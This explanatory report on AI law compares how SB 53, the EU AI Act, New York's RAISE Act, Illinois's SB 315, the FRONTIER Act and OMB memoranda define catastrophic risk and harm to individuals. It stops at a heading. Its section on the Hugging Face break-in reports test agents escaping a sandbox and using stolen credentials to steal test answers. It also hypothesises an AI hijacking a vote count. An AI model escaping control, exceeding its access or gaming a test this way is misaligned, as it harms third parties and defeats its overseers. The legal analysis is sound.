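# How AI policy documents distinguish catastrophic risk, harm to individuals and concentrated power

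## What AI policy documents are and how they speak of risk and harm

AI policy documents are texts in which governments, international bodies, companies and experts set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some are enforced with fines, while others are not binding. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Journalists tend to call all of this "AI legislation", although the bills can cover subjects as different as faked images and AI systems that escape human control.

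Three kinds of danger recur in these texts. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, sudden harm. Harm to individuals is injury, loss or violation of rights that identifiable people suffer. Concentrated power is control over people, resources or institutions by very few people or organisations. It is unaccountable if no court, voter, legislature or competitor can question, correct or remove those who hold it. Lawmakers use different tools for each danger, so how they distinguish the three matters a good deal, though how much depends on the type of document they are writing.

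### Kinds of document and their force

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. A typical example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the final text by 29 to 8. It imposed no duties before the governor, Gavin Newsom, approved it on 29 September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a regulation, the EU's nearest equivalent to a statute, and applies directly in every member state.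 Its numbered articles create the duties. The recitals before them explain the Act's purpose, and judges use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies they oversee. It can be issued and revoked quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided for reports on large computing clusters and identity checks on cloud providers' customers. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

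Agencies write both regulations and guidance, which outsiders easily confuse. Regulations, such as California's rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems, are binding, much like statutes. Guidance only explains how the agency interprets the law. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is guidance. It tells companies that spam filters and shopping suggestions face few or no rules under the AI Act and that requirements tighten as risk rises. A court may reject an agency's interpretation, but a prudent company follows it anyway because the agency chooses whom to investigate.

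A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. It affects companies mostly through the national laws that implement it. A declaration can look similar yet have no legal force. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to at a summit in Britain, repeatedly uses phrases like "we resolve" and "as appropriate", which no court could enforce.

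Companies choose how far to follow voluntary codes and their own safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. Several companies had already been writing similar documents voluntarily before SB 53 required large developers to have a "frontier AI framework", which the statute defines, in CounselStack's copy, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

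Expert reports and company proposals for new laws have no legal force either, though they may be influential. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts and made no policy recommendations. Newsom commissioned another expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It backs no particular bill but favours public disclosure and the reporting of harmful events, both of which were in SB 53 three months later.

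Preemption is when federal law displaces state law in the US. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would displace state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). People could disagree about whether that phrase covers a state law on how employers use a hiring tool. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

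States likewise displace their cities' rules. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted from 2025 onwards that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Plural Policy's digest (2025). The clause doesn't cover a city ordinance against biased hiring software, so the kind of risk determines which government may act. Similarly, the EU's AI Act stops member states from adding national restrictions on AI unless the Act itself allows them, as Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

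### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to screen housing benefit claims. The system learned from old case files, in which officials had investigated people born abroad far more often than others. It now stops payment on claims that resemble the ones officials used to suspect.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, gives two definitions from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. The skewed case files are the hazard, the wrongful stop on a valid claim is the hazardous event, and the harm is what the claimant then suffers, such as an eviction. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. This definition of risk is a rare point of agreement, shared by engineers, Bengio and colleagues, and the AI Act, in the European Commission's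 *Article 3* text.

Still, the legal definition of risk as a "combination" of probability and severity doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose 100,000 people with valid claims apply each year, and the system wrongly stops 2 per cent of them, who lose $500 each. The expected loss is 100,000 × 0.02 × $500, or $1 million a year. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a fault wipes out the whole payment system and costs every claimant $1,000. That would be a loss of $100 million, but the expected loss is $100,000 a year, a tenth of the expected loss from everyday errors. An agency that ranks dangers by expected loss will deal with the everyday errors first, while one that fears the worst case will start with the collapse. Both approaches fit the legal definition because both combine probability with severity.

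The sum also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose 20,000 of the claimants were born abroad, and the system wrongly stops 6 per cent of their claims (1,200 people) but only 1 per cent of everyone else's (800 people). The total is still 2,000 and the expected loss is still $1 million, but there is now a case that the system discriminates, which an even spread of errors would not have supported. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project of German and American researchers, examines this problem in the AI Act, where the word "risk" implies quantities but the fundamental rights that the Act protects call for qualitative judgement.

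Severity is how bad the harm is for those it reaches. Scale is how far it reaches, from one household to several countries. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. Back payment can restore the $500, but it may not restore the flat, and it cannot restore the health of someone who spent the winter without one. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, treats all of these as dimensions of harm and adds that some harms, such as psychological ones, are hard to measure.

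The OECD also separates an "AI incident", in which harm has occurred, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident. Engineers use "hazard" slightly differently, to mean the source of harm rather than the event. The AI Act's term for an incident is "serious incident". Harm to health or property must be serious to qualify, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights doesn't have to meet either condition, so one unlawful refusal of a benefit could qualify.

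### The three kinds of risk and where they came from

The benefit system is an example of harm to individuals, since its victims can be individually identified. An example of catastrophic risk is someone using a highly capable AI model to help make a pathogen that kills thousands. State laws add a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Power can become concentrated without anyone dying or losing a payment, as when a single company comes to run a country's benefit, tax and police systems on terms that prevent officials from inspecting the software and ministers from changing supplier.

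Rights and discrimination were the first of these concerns to shape the documents. Bommasani and colleagues recount that from 2018 California, and then other states, put conditions on automated decisions with legal effects. Courts' use of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for risk, also raised worries about racial bias. Catastrophe entered government texts around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The summit's declaration still lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, but then discusses the most capable models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Some critics thought this was a mistake. *Annex A*, Read's briefing for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, reports that the Distributed AI Research Institute and others think catastrophic risk distracts from harms already under way. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that talk of safety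 was premature until someone could design an AI as capable as a dog, but this argument has become less convincing since.

Concentrated power became a separate concern later. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention it. In the list of catastrophic risks that Read takes from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, it appears only as an example of malicious use, where AI-enabled censorship and surveillance "help concentrate power". This leaves out power that becomes concentrated lawfully. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named concentrated power among AI's wider impacts in a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, but no section of the report is titled after it. The 2026 edition also dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

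### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition is awkward in a statute, because a developer needs to know whether the law applies before anyone has measured what the model can do. Lawmakers have therefore mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training to decide which models a law covers.

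Training is the process in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in response to examples. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. In SB 53 the threshold is 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. A developer that trains a model above this threshold must publish a safety framework if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the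 previous year.

The European threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision. Systemic risk here means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can affect the whole EU market or society. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the risks that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures.

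Computation is only a proxy for danger, as the people who chose it know. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer capable models as methods improve. The European Commission's *Recital 111* text therefore calls for regular adjustments to the threshold and for capability benchmarks alongside it. California's technology department must review its definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

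### What follows from the category

The benefit system might be a small statistical model that took very little computation to train, in which case SB 53 would not apply to its developer. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, was aimed at such systems. It required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, through risk management and impact assessments. But it would have done little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because that harm is not discrimination. Curl and Rozenshtein use these two laws to argue that no single "AI bill" can address all the risks of AI.

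The evidence for harm to individuals also differs from the evidence for catastrophic risk. An investigator who suspects that the benefit system is unfair can compare its error rates across groups, but it is hard to agree on what counts as fair, because researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions and many are incompatible. A catastrophe that has not happened leaves no record to examine. Alongside observed harm, Bommasani and colleagues accept evidence from modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

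Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish two kinds of remedy, prevention and response. Prevention is more valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires prediction and may also restrict harmless uses. Response lets a legal system learn from what went wrong, but victims must bear the loss first and seek compensation afterwards. Whether a harm is catastrophic or individual does not by itself determine which remedy is better. People who depend on housing benefit, for example, are among the least able to pay a lawyer and wait two years, which is a reason to test the screening system before it goes into use.

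Concentrated power fits this scheme least well. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI's harms into six categories, and concentrated power is not one of them, though they mention it in passing under economic harm. They treat it chiefly as a factor in designing any intervention, asking whether a given rule would spread or concentrate control over AI. They also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries acquire the lobbying power to capture their regulators. If Wu is right, a fine from the regulator is a doubtful remedy for concentrated power, because the regulator's own independence is at risk.

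## How laws define catastrophic risk

American legislators have attached a casualty figure to only one of the three dangers, catastrophic risk. California did so first, in SB 53. New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same words, and a bill in Congress would write them into federal law. The legal definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "catastrophe", because a danger must meet all of several criteria to qualify.

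### California's definition, clause by clause

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to damage to or loss of property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without human oversight, or escapes control.

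California's SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". American courts usually call an event foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. In SB 53 both adjectives describe the risk, so the harm itself may be unlikely. Suppose a developer's tests point to a 1-in-200 chance that someone will use its model to make a nerve agent and release it in a city. That risk is arguably foreseeable and material. An earlier version of New York's bill was narrower. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a standard that a 1-in-200 chance would not meet. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold only for severity, so how probable the harm must be remains a matter of judgement.

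The developer may create the risk by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, but the other three activities can involve models that never leave the company. For example, a developer could create a catastrophic risk by running an unreleased model on its own computers, or by keeping it where thieves can copy it. The developer does not have to be the main cause of the harm, which in the nerve agent example is the attacker. The developer's conduct need only have contributed "materially", though the statute gives no measure of that either.

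"More than 50" means at least 51 casualties, which summaries of the law often get wrong. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count toward the same total, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would make 55 casualties. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. The law has no higher tier, so a risk to 51 people falls in the same legal category as a risk to five million.

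Property can be tangible or intangible, which should cover data as well as buildings, but a fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroys company records worth $200 million and the company's shares then lose $3 billion in value, only the $200 million counts under the law. Losing a job, a vote or one's privacy is hard to describe as loss of property.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a closed list of causes, so its duties apply only to the dangers the law names. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes cyberattacks and the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretence, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Another listed cause is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

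These causes leave some odd gaps. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model, step by step, to shut down a hospital network, and 80 patients die. The gang supervises the attack, so the model is not acting without human oversight. Software is not one of the four kinds of weapon. The model has also followed its user's instructions throughout, although a prosecutor might argue that it evaded the developer's control if the gang had tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The reference to murder, which is on the list while manslaughter is not, is also awkward. Murder usually requires a more culpable state of mind than manslaughter, so a court asked to imagine a human doing what the model did would have to decide what that person was thinking.

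### What the definition excludes

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as a recipe in a chemistry textbook. The other source cannot be a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model to which frontier models belong, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution from the developer's conduct.

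The remaining exclusion reads, in full, "Lawful activity of the federal government". It does not mention the state's own agencies, local police or foreign governments, so their use of a frontier model could in principle create a catastrophic risk under the statute. It also does not exclude unlawful federal activity. The statute does not specify who decides what is lawful, or when. A developer has to assess its risks in advance, while a court may take years to rule on a surveillance programme or a military operation. Until then, a developer could treat whatever the government's lawyers have approved as lawful and leave it out of its assessment.

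SB 53 and the federal bill use the same words to exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions. A state has little power under the US Constitution to regulate the federal government, which may explain the exclusion in SB 53. SB 53 also gives way where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Congress is not under the same constitutional limit, so that limit does not explain the exclusion in the federal bill. The federal government could be the most powerful user of a frontier model, and it has a large part in making the laws that determine whether its activity is excluded.

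### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it replaced an earlier term for the harm with "catastrophic risk", kept the same general categories of model conduct and specified that the harm must come from a single incident. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California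 and New York.

The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House members behind the earlier preemption draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk also matters to the states, because the bill would stop them from imposing new substantive duties on developers about that risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

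| Law | Harm it counts | Weapons it lists | Other causes it lists | Is loss of control a reportable incident if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without human oversight; evading control | No |
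| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Federal bill, FRONTIER Act | Same | Same, plus cyber weapons | Same | Yes |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the state laws in its clause on weapons. It adds cyber weapons, which closes the gap in the hospital example, at least if a court accepts that the gang's software is a weapon. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". This wording is broader than California's because it would cover a model that gave a terrorist one elementary but unpublished tip. It is also narrower, because if a model gave a beginner expert help by coaching them through published papers, its developer could argue that all of it was already public.

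New York and Illinois differ from California over who can be a developer. All three states define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person through a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", and the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same list. California's SB 53 has no such list. A government, lawful or not, that trained its own frontier model would apparently not be a developer in New York or Illinois.

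California has a second definition in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. It repeats the first but covers any foundation model, including those below the compute threshold. The law can therefore protect an employee who warns of a catastrophic risk even if the model is too small for the developer's other duties to apply.

### Four invented cases

Suppose that 60 people die in one incident. That is enough deaths to meet the definition, so whether the incident counts depends on whether its cause is on the list. It would count if the deaths came from a pathogen that someone made with a frontier model's expert help, but not if a hospital's model miscalculated 60 doses in one night. A dosing error is neither a weapon nor a cyberattack, an honest one would not be murder if a human made it, and the model has not evaded anyone's control.

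Suppose that a model causes one death in each of 600 separate incidents. Ten times as many people have died, but the words "single incident" exclude all of them, whatever the cause. A prosecutor could reply that 600 deaths from one faulty release are one incident, since the statute leaves the word undefined. But the incident has to involve the model *doing* something on the list, which suggests that the word refers to each act of the model and not to the developer's decision to release it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI with allegations that include its chatbot coaching people to kill themselves. If the allegations are true, this kind of harm happens to one person at a time.

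Under SB 53, a fraud that takes $10 from each of 150 million people can count as a catastrophe if an unsupervised model commits it and a court treats it as one incident. The fraud is theft by false pretence, and the total loss of $1.5 billion exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold. The definition would not cover a retailer's staff using a model to raise prices by $10, because a supervised price rise is not on the list of covered conduct. Nor would it cover a $10 fall in the value of each person's shares, which the equity clause excludes. Even 600 deaths would not meet the definition if they occurred separately, because the harm must come from a single incident.

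Suppose a small group seizes power by having its AI model break into the election authority's computers and alter the vote count without human supervision. This is an autonomous cyberattack, which is one of the causes the statute lists. But the takeover would not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophe, because it causes no casualties and no significant property loss. The exclusion for lawful federal activity is therefore irrelevant, and the result would be the same even if a court ruled the takeover criminal.

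### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the company's account, as Boone reports it, the agents escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

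On these facts, the agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful oversight, and evaded their developer's control. Both acts are on SB 53's list. The law also covers a developer's own use of its models, including internal tests like this one. But there are no reports of injuries, and five datasets are unlikely to be worth $1 billion, so the break-in was not a catastrophe under SB 53's definition of harm.

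The agents' escape from a sandbox into another company's servers could still be evidence of a catastrophic *risk*, because the definition concerns what might happen, and models that can do this might also be able to break into a power grid's systems. But the duty to report depends mostly on harm that has already occurred. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and under SB 53 a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. One other clause might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were in a test of hacking skill, and it is debatable whether that test was designed to elicit this kind of deception.

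Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, argued that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and reported that Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, called this a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would clearly have covered the break-in, since it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

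On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The claims that Xinhua describes rest on two much older parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects a community's shared rights. Neither has a casualty threshold. In allegations that remain unproven, Bonta says OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

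*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is also the first requirement in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the state would still have had to meet the next one. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents if nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive OpenAI in the way the statute describes.

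Suing under older law carries smaller penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a defendant would need 400 violations to reach the $1 million that a single serious violation of SB 53 can cost. But Bonta also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and these could matter more to a company of its size.

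### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help select targets. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

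Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is therefore possible that no frontier model helped choose the target.

The strike killed more than twice as many people as SB 53 requires, in a single incident, but it probably falls outside the definition on any account of the facts. If Claude made no material difference, the definition does not apply, and the exclusion for harm in combination with other software confirms this. If Claude did make a difference, the strike would still need one of the listed causes. A missile is not a listed weapon, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model escaped control. The remaining cause is a crime committed without "meaningful"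 human oversight, but if a human made the final decision, there was at least some oversight. Someone might argue that officers who approve targets at great speed are not exercising meaningful oversight, but they would also have to show that the same conduct by a human would be murder or assault, which is hard to establish for a mistake in wartime.

SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A mistaken attack on a school can be lawful, because the law of war depends heavily on what the attackers knew and which precautions they took. If the strike was lawful, the exclusion applies regardless of what the AI did, and if it was unlawful, the other obstacles remain. Even if the investigation eventually finds that AI was largely to blame, a developer could have assessed every catastrophic risk that SB 53 names without considering the military's choice of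 targets.

### The argument over the number

The usual argument for defining catastrophic risk precisely, rather than writing "grave harm" and leaving the rest to the courts, is certainty. A developer who faces penalties of up to $1 million needs to know which dangers to assess, and an agency with a vague mandate might treat every serious accident as a catastrophe. A high numerical threshold also keeps the law narrow. The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models". A company that meets the same definition in several places can also assess its risks once. Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53 when it published a framework for legislation in June.

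The death threshold makes the definition look more certain than it is. Developers have to apply it before any incident, when nobody can forecast whether a cyberattack on a water utility would kill 40 people or 60. The rest of their judgement depends on the less precise terms "foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful".

Politico obtained a confidential bill drafted by Anthropic that would let the government block a model's release only if the model could cause harm on the scale that SB 53 describes. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked this threshold, remarking that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem". An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

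The joke is a little unfair as a point about prevention. A model that could help someone kill 49 people with a pathogen could almost certainly help them kill 51, and a sensible developer would treat the two dangers as the same. The objection is stronger for harms that are large in total but never come in large incidents, such as the 600 separate deaths. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10, or to any other number, would not cover those harms while the words "single incident" remain.

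The figures are also hard to change. California's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but the review does not cover "catastrophic risk". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but it could not change the casualty figure or the $1 billion property figure. Inflation will gradually make the property test, but not the casualty test, easier to meet. At 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today.

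The effect of a catastrophic-risk threshold depends on which other laws cover harms below it. SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place, which is why California could sue over a break-in that hurt nobody. A developer whose model caused 49 deaths there could still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. Anthropic's draft, as TechSpot describes it, would bar every other federal department and agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Under such a clause, no federal agency could stop a model that threatened 49 lives.

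## How laws define harm to individuals

There is no single legal definition of harm to individuals comparable to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers describe it by the right breached, the decision an AI system influences, or the kind of injury that results. These approaches overlap, and an injury to one person can qualify under any of them, whereas fifty deaths would not meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

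### Breach of a right

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, mostly the companies that develop them, to report every "serious incident". The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Act Incident Notification* points out that the word "any" means one result is enough and does not rank the four by severity.

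SB 53 lists causes, while the European definition lists results. SB 53 would therefore not count the deaths caused by the hospital model that miscalculated 60 doses in one night, but the first death would be a serious incident under the European definition. If the dosing model is itself a medical device, however, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). That leaves reporting of the deaths to the EU's separate rules on medical devices.

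Fundamental rights can be breached without an injury in the ordinary sense. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out these rights, such as equal treatment and the protection of personal data, and other EU laws set the related obligations. If a recruitment system rejects a woman because of her sex, that is a breach even if she soon finds a better job.

Read literally, this clause covers even a single unlawful rejection, but the European Commission interprets it more narrowly in its draft guidance. It argues that providers should report a breach only if it seriously affects these rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive reports about incidents that need no action. That worry is reasonable, but the Commission is adding a minimum number of affected people that is not in the law, without saying what it is. A provider whose system unlawfully rejects 40 people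 therefore has to guess whether to report it.

The draft has no such limit for death or ill health. It counts a psychological disease as serious harm to health if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. For property, it suggests a minimum of 5 per cent of the purchase price. Damage of about €1,000 to a €20,000 car, roughly a millionth of SB 53's property threshold, could therefore be serious, provided the car can no longer serve its purpose.

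The words "directly or indirectly" matter because AI systems often harm people through somebody else's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the wrong treatment harms the patient. The malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it.

### Effect of a decision

American federal guidance starts from the decision that an AI system influences. The Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, is the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum of April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, calls AI "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

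- an individual's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- an individual's or entity's access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- an individual's or entity's access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, such as classified information

An AI system can be high-impact because of its effect on a single individual or "entity", such as a small business that an agency refuses a loan. A benefit system that never made a mistake would still be high-impact because of how its decisions affect claimants. The European definition of a serious incident, by contrast, requires that harm has already occurred.

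OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including hiring, crime forecasting, limiting the reach of protected speech, and detecting fraud in government benefits. If a federal agency ran the housing benefit system described earlier, the presumption would apply. An official who thinks a listed use does not fit the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing. Agencies may not treat any system as "too simple to qualify", so the amount of computation is irrelevant. The requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover the decisions of private companies.

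Before 2025, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out two categories instead of one. This Biden administration memorandum created no rights for the public. AI was "rights-impacting" if it was a principal basis for a decision "concerning a specific individual or entity" with a legal or similarly significant effect, in the wording that the consultancy ML Strategies quoted. The law firm Seyfarth (2024) noted that agencies had to presume that a broad list of employment uses were rights-impacting. AI was "safety-impacting" if it had the "potential to significantly impact the safety of" human life, well-being or the climate, among other things, according to excerpts that Federal Budget IQ published.

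The Trump administration merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories of AI. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the result as narrower in focus and simpler for agencies to apply. The merger also removed a useful distinction between AI that informs decisions about identifiable people and AI that can harm people about whom nobody made a decision. A parole score affects a particular prisoner, while a failure in the software that controls a dam can drown anyone downstream. Agencies now apply the same minimum practices to both.

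The number of systems in that class depends heavily on the meaning of "principal basis". Kupor (2026), writing for the federal government's personnel office, applies the phrase to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Agencies must presume that résumé-screening software is high-impact. But Kupor argues that if an official independently examines an application and justifies the decision from the application itself, the software's summary is generally not a principal basis and the presumption no longer applies. If officials simply approve the software's output, the use is high-impact, however thorough the procedure looks on paper. The distinction is sensible but hard to check from outside. An applicant rejected because of a bad summary cannot see how carefully the official read the application, so checking depends largely on the agency's own records.

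### Type of injury

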